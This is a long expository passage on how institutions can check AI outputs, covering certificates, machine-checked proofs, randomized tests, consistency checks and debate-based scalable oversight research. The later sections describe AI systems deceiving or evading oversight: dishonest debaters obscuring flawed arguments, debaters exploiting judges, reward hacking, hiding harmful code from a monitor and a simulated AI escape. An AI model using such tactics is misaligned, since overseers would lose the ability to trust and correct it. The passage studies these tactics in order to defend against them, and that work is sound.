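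- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm almost instantly. But the formula sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). No rule can reverse this, since it would have to send one point back to three. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check these three results by hand, although nobody had found such a formula in 87 years.

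The three points are a certificate, which is information supplied with an answer that lets someone check it without redoing the work. A good certificate is quick to check and very hard to produce for a wrong answer. A model's written explanation usually fails the second condition, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI system gave an answer to a historical question that people could check almost as thoroughly. Much of the encryption on the internet uses equations called elliptic curves. The US standards agency, NIST, published a set of them in 2000. Each curve has a "seed", a 160-bit number that a fixed procedure scrambles to set one of the numbers in the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

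*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains why this worried people. As far as anyone knows, nearly all curves of this kind are secure, but the NSA could in principle have searched for a seed that produced a weak one. The agency had already put a backdoor into a different standard.

Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, remembered making the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a version of the story in which the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda told the same story when announcing a bounty for the sentence, but nobody found it.

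Anthropic asked an internal Claude model where the seeds came from without telling it about the joke. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and tested 34 possible combinations. In several seeds, certain bits were always zero, which is typical of one particular generator. The model then worked out the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting number, which was the time on the computer's clock. The search took less than half an hour.

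Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the answer by writing a separate program. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the check works like this:

1. Start the generator with 871696354, the number computers use for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Take the output 20 bytes at a time. Each group of 20 bytes is a candidate seed.
3. Compare the 1,842nd candidate with the published seed. They are identical.

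This could hardly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and even if someone tried 10,000 candidates for each second, the chance of hitting an unrelated 160-bit seed would be less than one in 10³⁶. People who run the check don't have to trust Anthropic or follow the mathematics Claude used to work out the generator's state.

The answer also makes a backdoor implausible. If the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 (about 2²⁶ choices) and any of the first 16 usable candidates (2⁴), it would have had about 2³⁰ seeds to choose from. The best-known theory of how it might have planted a weakness needed about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many.

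NIST published about half of the candidates that pass the known tests, and Valsorda found no good reason why the NSA skipped the others. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* adds that the seed of another curve, B-163, is still unexplained.

A certificate can show that an answer is right without showing how anyone reached it. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* describes a prize of one bitcoin for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key with a quantum computer. The researcher Yuval Adam replaced the quantum computer's output with random noise and still recovered the key in a similar number of attempts. A key that short has at most 32,768 possible values, so guessing and checking is enough to find it. The recovered key was correct, but it was no evidence of what the quantum computer could do. An institution should be similarly careful about treating one correct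 answer from an AI system as evidence that the next will be correct.

### Proof checkers

Few mathematical results have a certificate as short as three points. The certificate is usually a proof, which may run to hundreds of pages, and expert readers can miss mistakes in it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so exactly that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

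To prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even, an author has to supply a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. If the author supplies m + n, the kernel can confirm the equation from the rules of arithmetic, but if the author supplies m × n, the proof fails. The check is the same whether the author is a professor or an AI system whose methods nobody understands.

Lean allows an author to add new assumptions (axioms) or leave a gap marked with the word "sorry". Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs a list of its axioms and gaps. The kernel could also have a bug, so careful reviewers run the proof through several kernels written by different people.

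Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) did all this for a proof that Anthropic published on 2 December 2026. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space that respect addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a part of the space whose points the operator never moves outside it. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that mathematicians had long wondered whether every operator of a certain kind must have an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator of that kind without one. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from scratch and found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The proof also passed checks by three kernels, each written in a different programming language.

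Computer checking matters even more when a proof is too long to read. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, one person working full-time would need about 12 years to read it. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted the proof and that nobody can explain why it works. People now know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why, but knowing that it is true may be enough for someone applying it.

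### The specification problem

A specification is the exact statement of what an answer, proof or program must satisfy. A proof checker can confirm that a proof meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people meant. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

Changing one word in a formal statement can make a valid proof establish the wrong result. The invariant subspace problem that Claude settled is about Hilbert spaces, which have a notion of angle as well as distance. Mathematicians had known for decades that the answer is no in the wider class of Banach spaces. A Lean file that said "Banach" instead of "Hilbert" could pass every kernel and prove only what they already knew. *Go Check Yourself* therefore traced each term in the formal statement back to its definition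 and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces.

Two 2026 proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also show why the exact statement of a result matters. In September, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* described a proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge that needs no outside force. The second result is stronger, but a headline could describe both in the same words.

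A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people have much less to check. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean, plus the definitions those lines use, and many mathematicians can read them.

Government policies are harder to specify than theorems because their terms have less settled definitions. Suppose parliament asks for a tax reform in which no household loses more than 2% of its income. An AI system designs one and supplies a formal proof that the new rules meet this condition. But the definition of income used in the proof leaves out housing benefit, so a family that loses €3,000 of housing benefit doesn't count as losing anything. The proof is valid, but the reform doesn't do what parliament asked. To notice this, somebody has to read the definition of income and know enough about benefits to see what is missing.

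### Random checks

A few random tests can sometimes check an enormous calculation. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this for matrix multiplication, a common operation in economic models. A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose an AI system outputs C as the product of the matrices A and B. The checker can avoid repeating the multiplication by making a list r of random 0s and 1s and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match.

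For example, let matrix A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the AI system gives the last number as 51.

| Random list r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

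Two of the four possible lists expose the mistake. In general, at least half of the possible lists expose a wrong product. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, in some column j. The wrong product passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. In the row containing d, the entry of Dr is d times the jth number in r, plus terms that depend only on the other numbers in r. Changing the jth number from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes this entry by d, so it can be zero for at most one of the two choices.

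A wrong matrix product passes one round of Freivalds' test with a probability of at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes 64 billion individual multiplications. Each round of the test takes about 48 million, so 20 rounds take about 960 million, or about one sixty-seventh as many.

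Random checking is much less effective when each test looks at only one place. Suppose an AI system draws up a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, and it breaks one of them. A random check of one requirement misses the fault 99% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the organiser needs enough checks, k, to make

0.99ᵏ ≤ 0.05,

which means 299 of them. It would be quicker to go through all 100 requirements once, as long as the organiser can do so without slipping.

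Freivalds' test works well because every round combines all the entries in the matrix, so a single wrong number affects half of all possible tests. The fault in the schedule, by contrast, affects only one test in 100. In the early 1990s computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten so that an error anywhere in it shows up in many places, and a checker needs to look at only a few of them. But this works only for claims already in exact mathematical form, which excludes most of what ministries and courts write.

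### Checking by asking questions

In an interactive proof, a weaker party questions a stronger one. The prover makes a claim and answers questions about it, while the verifier chooses the questions and decides whether to accept. A good procedure has two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier will very probably accept it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier will very probably reject it, whatever the prover does.

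Suppose two folders look identical to a colour-blind official, and a colleague claims that one is red and the other green. The official hides the folders, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The colleague can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but has to guess if they are the same. Someone who was guessing would have less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row, so after twenty correct answers the official can be almost certain that the colours differ.

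In theory the verifier is a computer program that never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what happens when it is a person who gets tired and sometimes slips. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The reviewer fixes the claim, the records it depends on, and the greatest acceptable risk δ of accepting it if it is false.
2. In each round, the reviewer chooses something to check, the AI system supplies the details, and the reviewer carries out the check.
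3. If a check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. Each pass raises an evidence score, which starts at 1.
4. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the allotted rounds run out first.

The amount the score rises depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim would pass the check if the reviewer carried it out perfectly, and c the lowest probability that the reviewer does carry it out correctly. The reviewer then catches a false claim with a probability of at least c(1 − q), so it passes with a probability of at most

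1 − c(1 − q).

Each pass divides the score by this number. For a perfectly executed round of Freivalds' test, the number is 1/2, so the score doubles. For a perfect random check of the schedule, it is 0.99, so the score rises by only about 1%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim is accepted with a probability of at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its answers to mislead the reviewer. When the claim is false, the score does not rise on average, because the chance of failing and losing everything at least cancels out the gain from passing. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with €1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching €20.

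The second result is that the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probability that the AI system answers adequately and the probability that the human reviewer checks correctly. Extra rounds make it harder for a false claim to be accepted, but they also give the reviewer more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

A review can therefore be too long as well as too short. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer gets the first check right 98.5% of the time and becomes 0.1 percentage points less reliable with each round. Even a perfect check would miss a false claim 20% of the time. If the reviewer wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, the calculation guarantees both for any review of two to 11 rounds.

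Splitting a job into small checks can also help. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five rounds of Freivalds' test, at the same total effort. They allow at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and a 10% chance of rejecting a right one.

| Method | Risk of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right one |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply once | up to 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
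| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | up to 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

Only the five rounds meet both limits, but this depends on how hard the researchers assume each task is. If full multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would also meet both limits, and it would accept correct products more often than the five rounds do.

This procedure works poorly for the schedule. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the score takes 332 passes to reach 20. Even if the organiser were right 99.9% of the time, it would take 299 passes, and a perfect schedule would be guaranteed only about a 74% chance of acceptance.

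An AI system might use its answers to steer the reviewer away from a fault. The reviewer can counter this by following up suspicious answers in some rounds and making a random check in others, but this takes more rounds. The guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim. If an AI system revised a false claim and resubmitted it 20 times, with a 5% risk each time, the chance that a false version got through could be as high as 64%.

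Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure on people, but they have run simpler conversations between AI models, in which one model questioned another without having to carry out set checks. On difficult science questions, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers from a larger model, Sonnet 4.6, and 67% of the right ones. On a harder test, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Asking questions evidently helps little when the verifier can't judge the replies. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, has the same difficulty.

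### Consistency checks

Even when nobody can check an answer on its own, it may be possible to show that two answers can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for contradictions of this kind. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give them at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two figures is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

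Fluri and colleagues ran their main test on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. They compared Leela's scores before and after such changes in 200,000 positions. Leela scores a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Its score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 of them. Even a beginner can see that these scores contradict each other, without knowing the correct score, which may be beyond any grandmaster.

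Making the program stronger reduced the contradictions but did not remove them. When Leela examined eight times as many possible continuations, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A search that kept modifying the positions that caused the most trouble found up to nine times as many contradictions as a random search. A low failure rate on ordinary cases therefore gives little assurance if somebody has a reason to look for the exceptions.

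Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in language models too. GPT-4 and an earlier model, GPT-3.5-turbo, made forecasts in which sporting records got worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. GPT-3.5-turbo was also sometimes more likely to grant bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. Both models are now obsolete, but the same tests work on new ones.

A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and others, 2024), measured how serious a contradiction is by calculating how much a trader could earn by betting against a model's forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it two bets, each paying €1 if that candidate wins, for €1.20 in total and pay out at most €1. Models that were more consistent by this measure also tended to prove more accurate once the outcomes were known, so consistency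 can give an early indication of how good a forecaster is.

But a consistent system can still be wrong. Suppose a model overestimates every tax by 10%. Its regional figures still add up to the national total, its growth rates are correct, and each tax has the right share of revenue. Comparing its forecasts with each other would never reveal the mistake. A supplier could also add a final step that adjusts the figures until they agree, which would remove the contradictions without correcting the errors that caused them. An institution should therefore keep some of its tests secret from the supplier.

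### What the ministry can check

None of these methods can confirm in advance that the finance ministry's deficit will be 2.8% of GDP, but they can check much of the work behind the forecast:

- A proof checker can confirm that the program applies the income tax rules correctly to every possible income, once lawyers and economists have agreed on a formal version of the rules.
- Freivalds' test can check the large matrix calculations that trace how a change in one industry affects the others.
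- An economist can ask where a customs figure came from and compare it with the original record. If the economist draws the figures at random from the full list, the number of errors also gives a fair estimate of the error rate in the rest.
- Consistency checks can compare forecasts with each other. The chance of a deficit above 4% must not be greater than the chance of one above 3%. The forecast should also stay the same if the economists change only the name of the governing party, which tests whether the model is telling ministers what they want to hear.

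These checks cannot test most of the important assumptions. Suppose the ministry can verify 2,600 of the forecast's 4,000 lines because they are sums or direct applications of tax law. Another 1,300 depend on things that will be known within a year, such as next month's fuel sales. The remaining 100 depend on judgements, such as how much people will cut their spending if they start to worry about their jobs. The ministry has checked 65% of the lines, but the 100 judgements might account for most of the possible error in the deficit forecast.

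For the lines that events will settle, the ministry can build up a track record much faster than it could with one deficit forecast a year. Monthly forecasts for 30 taxes give 360 results. These aren't independent, because a recession reduces many taxes at once. If the errors have an average correlation of 0.05, the formula for the effective number of advisers also applies here, and the 360 results are worth about 19 independent ones:

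360 / (1 + 359 × 0.05) ≈ 19.

That is still much better than one, although a year without a recession provides almost no evidence of how well the model will perform during a recession.

The ministry also has to score forecasts in a way that rewards honesty. For probabilities, it can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% will score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 100% will score 0.3, so exaggerating confidence makes the average score worse. The ministry should save every forecast before the outcome is known, with the version of the model that made it, so that nobody can later leave out the failures.

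### Certificates, later events, or neither

Other institutions can sort their questions in the same way, into those whose answers come with a certificate, those that events will eventually settle, and those that can be checked neither way.

| Institution | A certificate can settle it | Later events can settle it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | Does the program apply the tax rates now in law? | How much will VAT raise this year? | What would the deficit have been if VAT had gone up? |
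| Bank | Do the loan's repayments add up correctly? | Will this borrower repay? | Would a rejected applicant have repaid? |
| Court | Does the case the AI system cites exist, and does it contain the quoted words? | Will a suspect on bail appear for trial? | Would a jailed suspect have committed another crime? |
| Laboratory | Does this proof follow from its axioms? | Will this compound kill the bacteria? | Which of two research programmes would have taught us more? |

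Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. As Fluri and colleagues point out, nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the court keeps the suspect in jail. Similarly, a bank that rejects a loan applicant can't see whether that person would have repaid. The bank could lend to a small random selection of the applicants its model rejects. Some would default, but the bank would learn whether the model is turning away good customers. It would be wrong for a court to jail or release people at random for the same purpose.

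New evidence can also supply a certificate where there was none. For about 25 years, checking the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds seemed to depend on one person's memory, until a clock time let anyone check it. An institution can encourage checkable answers by asking suppliers for certificates and by accepting a somewhat worse answer if its staff can verify it. A delivery timetable that costs 2% more than the best one the AI system can find may be worth choosing if staff can confirm that it meets every deadline.

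Some questions in the last column aren't factual. An AI system can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and how much low-paid workers would gain, but no certificate or later event can settle how many lost jobs a given pay rise is worth. If the ministry's model recommends a wage, the minister should ask for the estimates separately from the recommendation, because the ministry may eventually be able to test the estimates.

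## Using other AI systems as checkers

Some questions, such as the 100 or so judgements in the finance ministry's forecast, come with no certificate, and events settle them too late or not at all. Asking a second AI model to check the first may not help the economists, because both models could make the same mistake, and if they disagree, the economists have to choose between two systems with more knowledge than their own. Researchers have therefore designed procedures meant to let a weaker judge get a reliable answer from stronger systems without having to trust any of them.

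### Consultancy, critique and debate

Suppose the ministry's model forecasts that revenue from corporation tax will rise by 6% next year, and an economist has to decide whether to accept this. There are three main ways to involve AI systems in the decision:

| Procedure | What the AI systems do | What the economist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One model argues for 6% and may answer the economist's questions. | One side of the case |
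| Critique | One model gives the forecast and its reasons. Another looks for faults, and may report that it found none. | The forecast and the critique |
| Debate | One model argues for 6% and another for a rival figure, such as 2%. Each reads and answers the other's arguments over several rounds. | Both sides of the case |

The economist decides in all three. In experiments, the judge is often a weaker AI model instead of a person. AI companies can also use the judge's verdicts in training by rewarding the model that wins.

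Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use. A consultant that is wrong can still make a good case, and nobody else is there to point out what it omits.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They expected lying to be harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false case while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. The opponent can then press on that part until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

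*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One AI system writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input, and the first system defends the function by working through it step by step. The reviewer objects to one step, which relies on a programming library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the institution using the program, such as a ministry, runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the change.

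Six rounds of debate can narrow a dispute over a million-step argument to a single step, if each round narrows it to a tenth of what was left. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power can get right answers to problems far too hard for it to solve alone, but their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither side can find

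Real debaters have limits that a dishonest one can exploit. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones so that neither side can tell which is wrong.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test can show the opponent that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false, but the opponent can only guess which. If the opponent guesses wrong, the rest of the debate is about a range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins. If the guess is right, the dishonest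 debater divides that range into ten again. The opponent has a one in a million chance of guessing right six times in a row.

A judge could run the same quick test, so a debate about prime numbers is unnecessary. But a policy argument can have the same structure. A model might argue that a tax cut will pay for itself, using 1,000 estimates of how particular firms will respond. A rival model may have good reason to think the total is far too high but be unable to identify which estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this problem appeared in earlier experiments without anyone trying to cause it.

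One solution is to make the first debater write out the whole argument in advance, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection. For the computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge needs to look at only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different debate rules. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim. Its opponent, the estimator, now only has to estimate how likely statements are to be true, rather than find the flaw.

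1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

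The prover earns a reward if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next or differ from the person's final verdict. The reward grows with the size of the error, but the prover earns it only if it predicted the error's direction. The prover also earns a reward at the start if the estimator's opening probability favours the prover's answer.

In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can assign a probability near 100% to the number not being prime, and a 10% probability to each of the ten ranges being the one with the factor. These probabilities are consistent. The prover cannot find the factor either, so it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten, the estimator's error for each part shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by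 making the argument obscure.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover, even when neither can find the flaw in the argument. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few parts. The bound on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each extra part, so dividing a claim into ten parts at once would take an enormous amount of computing power.

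An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the right answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the prover claims that most studies do. Someone would have to discredit at least 10 of the 40 to overturn this claim. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the studies tend to be wrong together, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 steps is much less stable, because it fails if any step fails. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and no two errors ever occur together, the proof is certain to contain an error.

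The procedure rejects a claim, even a true one, when every argument the prover can find for it is unstable. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but this rules out a lot of careful reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and prover-estimator debate for the rest. A ministry could divide a forecast similarly, sending the tax calculations to the proof checker and using debate for a claim supported by dozens of separate surveys.

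These theorems describe what training would reward on average, so they don't guarantee the right verdict on any particular question. They also assume that the person at the end judges correctly, and no one has yet shown that the procedure works in training. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

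### Debates with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on non-experts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, with one true and one false in each pair. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, a single copy defended one statement, true or false, and the judge could ask questions.

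Participants chose a statement beforehand and again afterwards, and rated their confidence both times. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The study analysed 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
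| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with groups voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The increases for ordinary debate and both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The researchers produced the voting results by regrouping judgements they had already collected, so these results are not separate experiments.

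The 16-point rise after debate probably overstates debate's advantage over consultancy. The people who read debates happened to start well below 50%, the score expected from guessing, while those in consultancy started just above it. The two groups finished about nine points apart. A judge who is right 58% of the time is still wrong in about two cases out of five. Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate.

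Confidence was more informative after a debate. Judges who read debates alone or before a group discussion gave correct final answers 61.3% of the time. When their confidence was at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% of their answers were correct. An institution could act on the confident verdicts and send the others for more work, though raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the judgements and hardly improved accuracy. Group discussion did not improve accuracy either, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

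### Debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with weaker AI models as judges and found no reliable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so debate gave them little new information but could still lead them to abandon a right answer. When the researchers instructed models to start from a false belief, debate corrected only some of them.

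Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). In panels that mixed models from different companies, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the formula for the effective number of advisers, which counts copies that err together as little more than one adviser. However, the researchers also gave the judges in mixed panels different personas, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from using different models.

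Two other studies from 2026 found clearer benefits for weak AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A critic independently assessed whether the solution was right and gave its reasons, and a weaker model then judged the solution. In the comparison without a critic, the judge saw only the proposer's solution and defence of it.

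The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairs the critic made no clear difference. Two things distinguished the pairs that benefited:

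- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It was not enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, which was true of all five pairs.
- The judge tested what the critic said. In one of the pairs that did not benefit, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

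A weak AI judge may also show automation bias. When it gets a critic's report, it may stop looking at the solution and rely on the report instead, just as radiologists relied on suggestions they thought came from an AI system.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique worked as well as a full debate. In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not give the same benefit, so the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more computing power.

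Differences in set-up explain much of the difference from Carro's results. In Carro's debates, one side always had to defend a falsehood, and a judge that did not know the relevant fact could not look it up. In Elasky's experiments, the critic was free to agree, and the judge could check what the critic pointed out by trying an input on the program or comparing a proposed rule with the puzzle. With only five pairs of models, the hypothesis that these two conditions matter is well supported but not established.

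### Letting the models settle it between themselves

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which models work together to resolve a disagreement instead of competing. It used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. In each round, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds, and a weaker model then gave the final answer.

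| How the weak judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| With no help | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two separate cases | 57.0% |
| After the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

One of the two models was always right, so picking between their answers at random would have been correct half the time. The judges did no better than that after a debate. They did better when the models tried to resolve their disagreement, but the judges contributed little to the improvement. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge for which Jiang and colleagues report this figure then adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The better model of each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so an institution that knew which model was better could have gotten slightly more answers right by using that model alone.

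Joint resolution still helps if nobody knows which model to trust. But it gives the institution an answer that two AI systems agree on, which doesn't mean that anyone has checked it. Jiang and colleagues warn of "agreement traps", in which the models agree on a wrong answer and their agreement makes it look more reliable. The researchers also assume that the models are honest. If one model were trying to mislead the other, the judge would be unlikely to notice.

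Training models through debate might work better than only using debate to judge their answers. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zachary Kenton and others in which such training reduced reward hacking, where a model gets high scores in ways its developers did not intend. But they also cite a study by Wells and others in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### When the gap in ability grows

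A checker that works on today's model may fail on the next one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. The paper measures ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven.

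Models played four games against each other. In a debate, a judge had to pick the right side. In a coding game, one model hid a harmful function in a program and another looked for it. The third game was Mafia, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly an enemy, and the fourth was a simulation in which one AI system tried to escape and another tried to stop it. Engels and colleagues then estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger:

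| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden code | 10.0% |
| Escape simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is far higher than the other three partly because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed in 50% of debates. All four figures fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Each small step is easier than one large step, but every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 66% of the time. In the hidden-code game, where the attacking side gained more from extra ability than the defending side did, lengthening the chain eventually stopped helping.

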